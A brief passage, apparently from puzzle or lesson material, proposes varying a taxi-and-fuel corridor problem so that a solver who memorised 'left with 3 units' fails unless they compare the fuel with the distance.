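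The last few questions could use a different corridor. If the destination moves to cell 4, the trip from cell 1 takes only three moves, so a taxi with 3 units of fuel goes right. Someone who has memorised "left with 3 units" instead of comparing the fuel with the distance will get this wrong.
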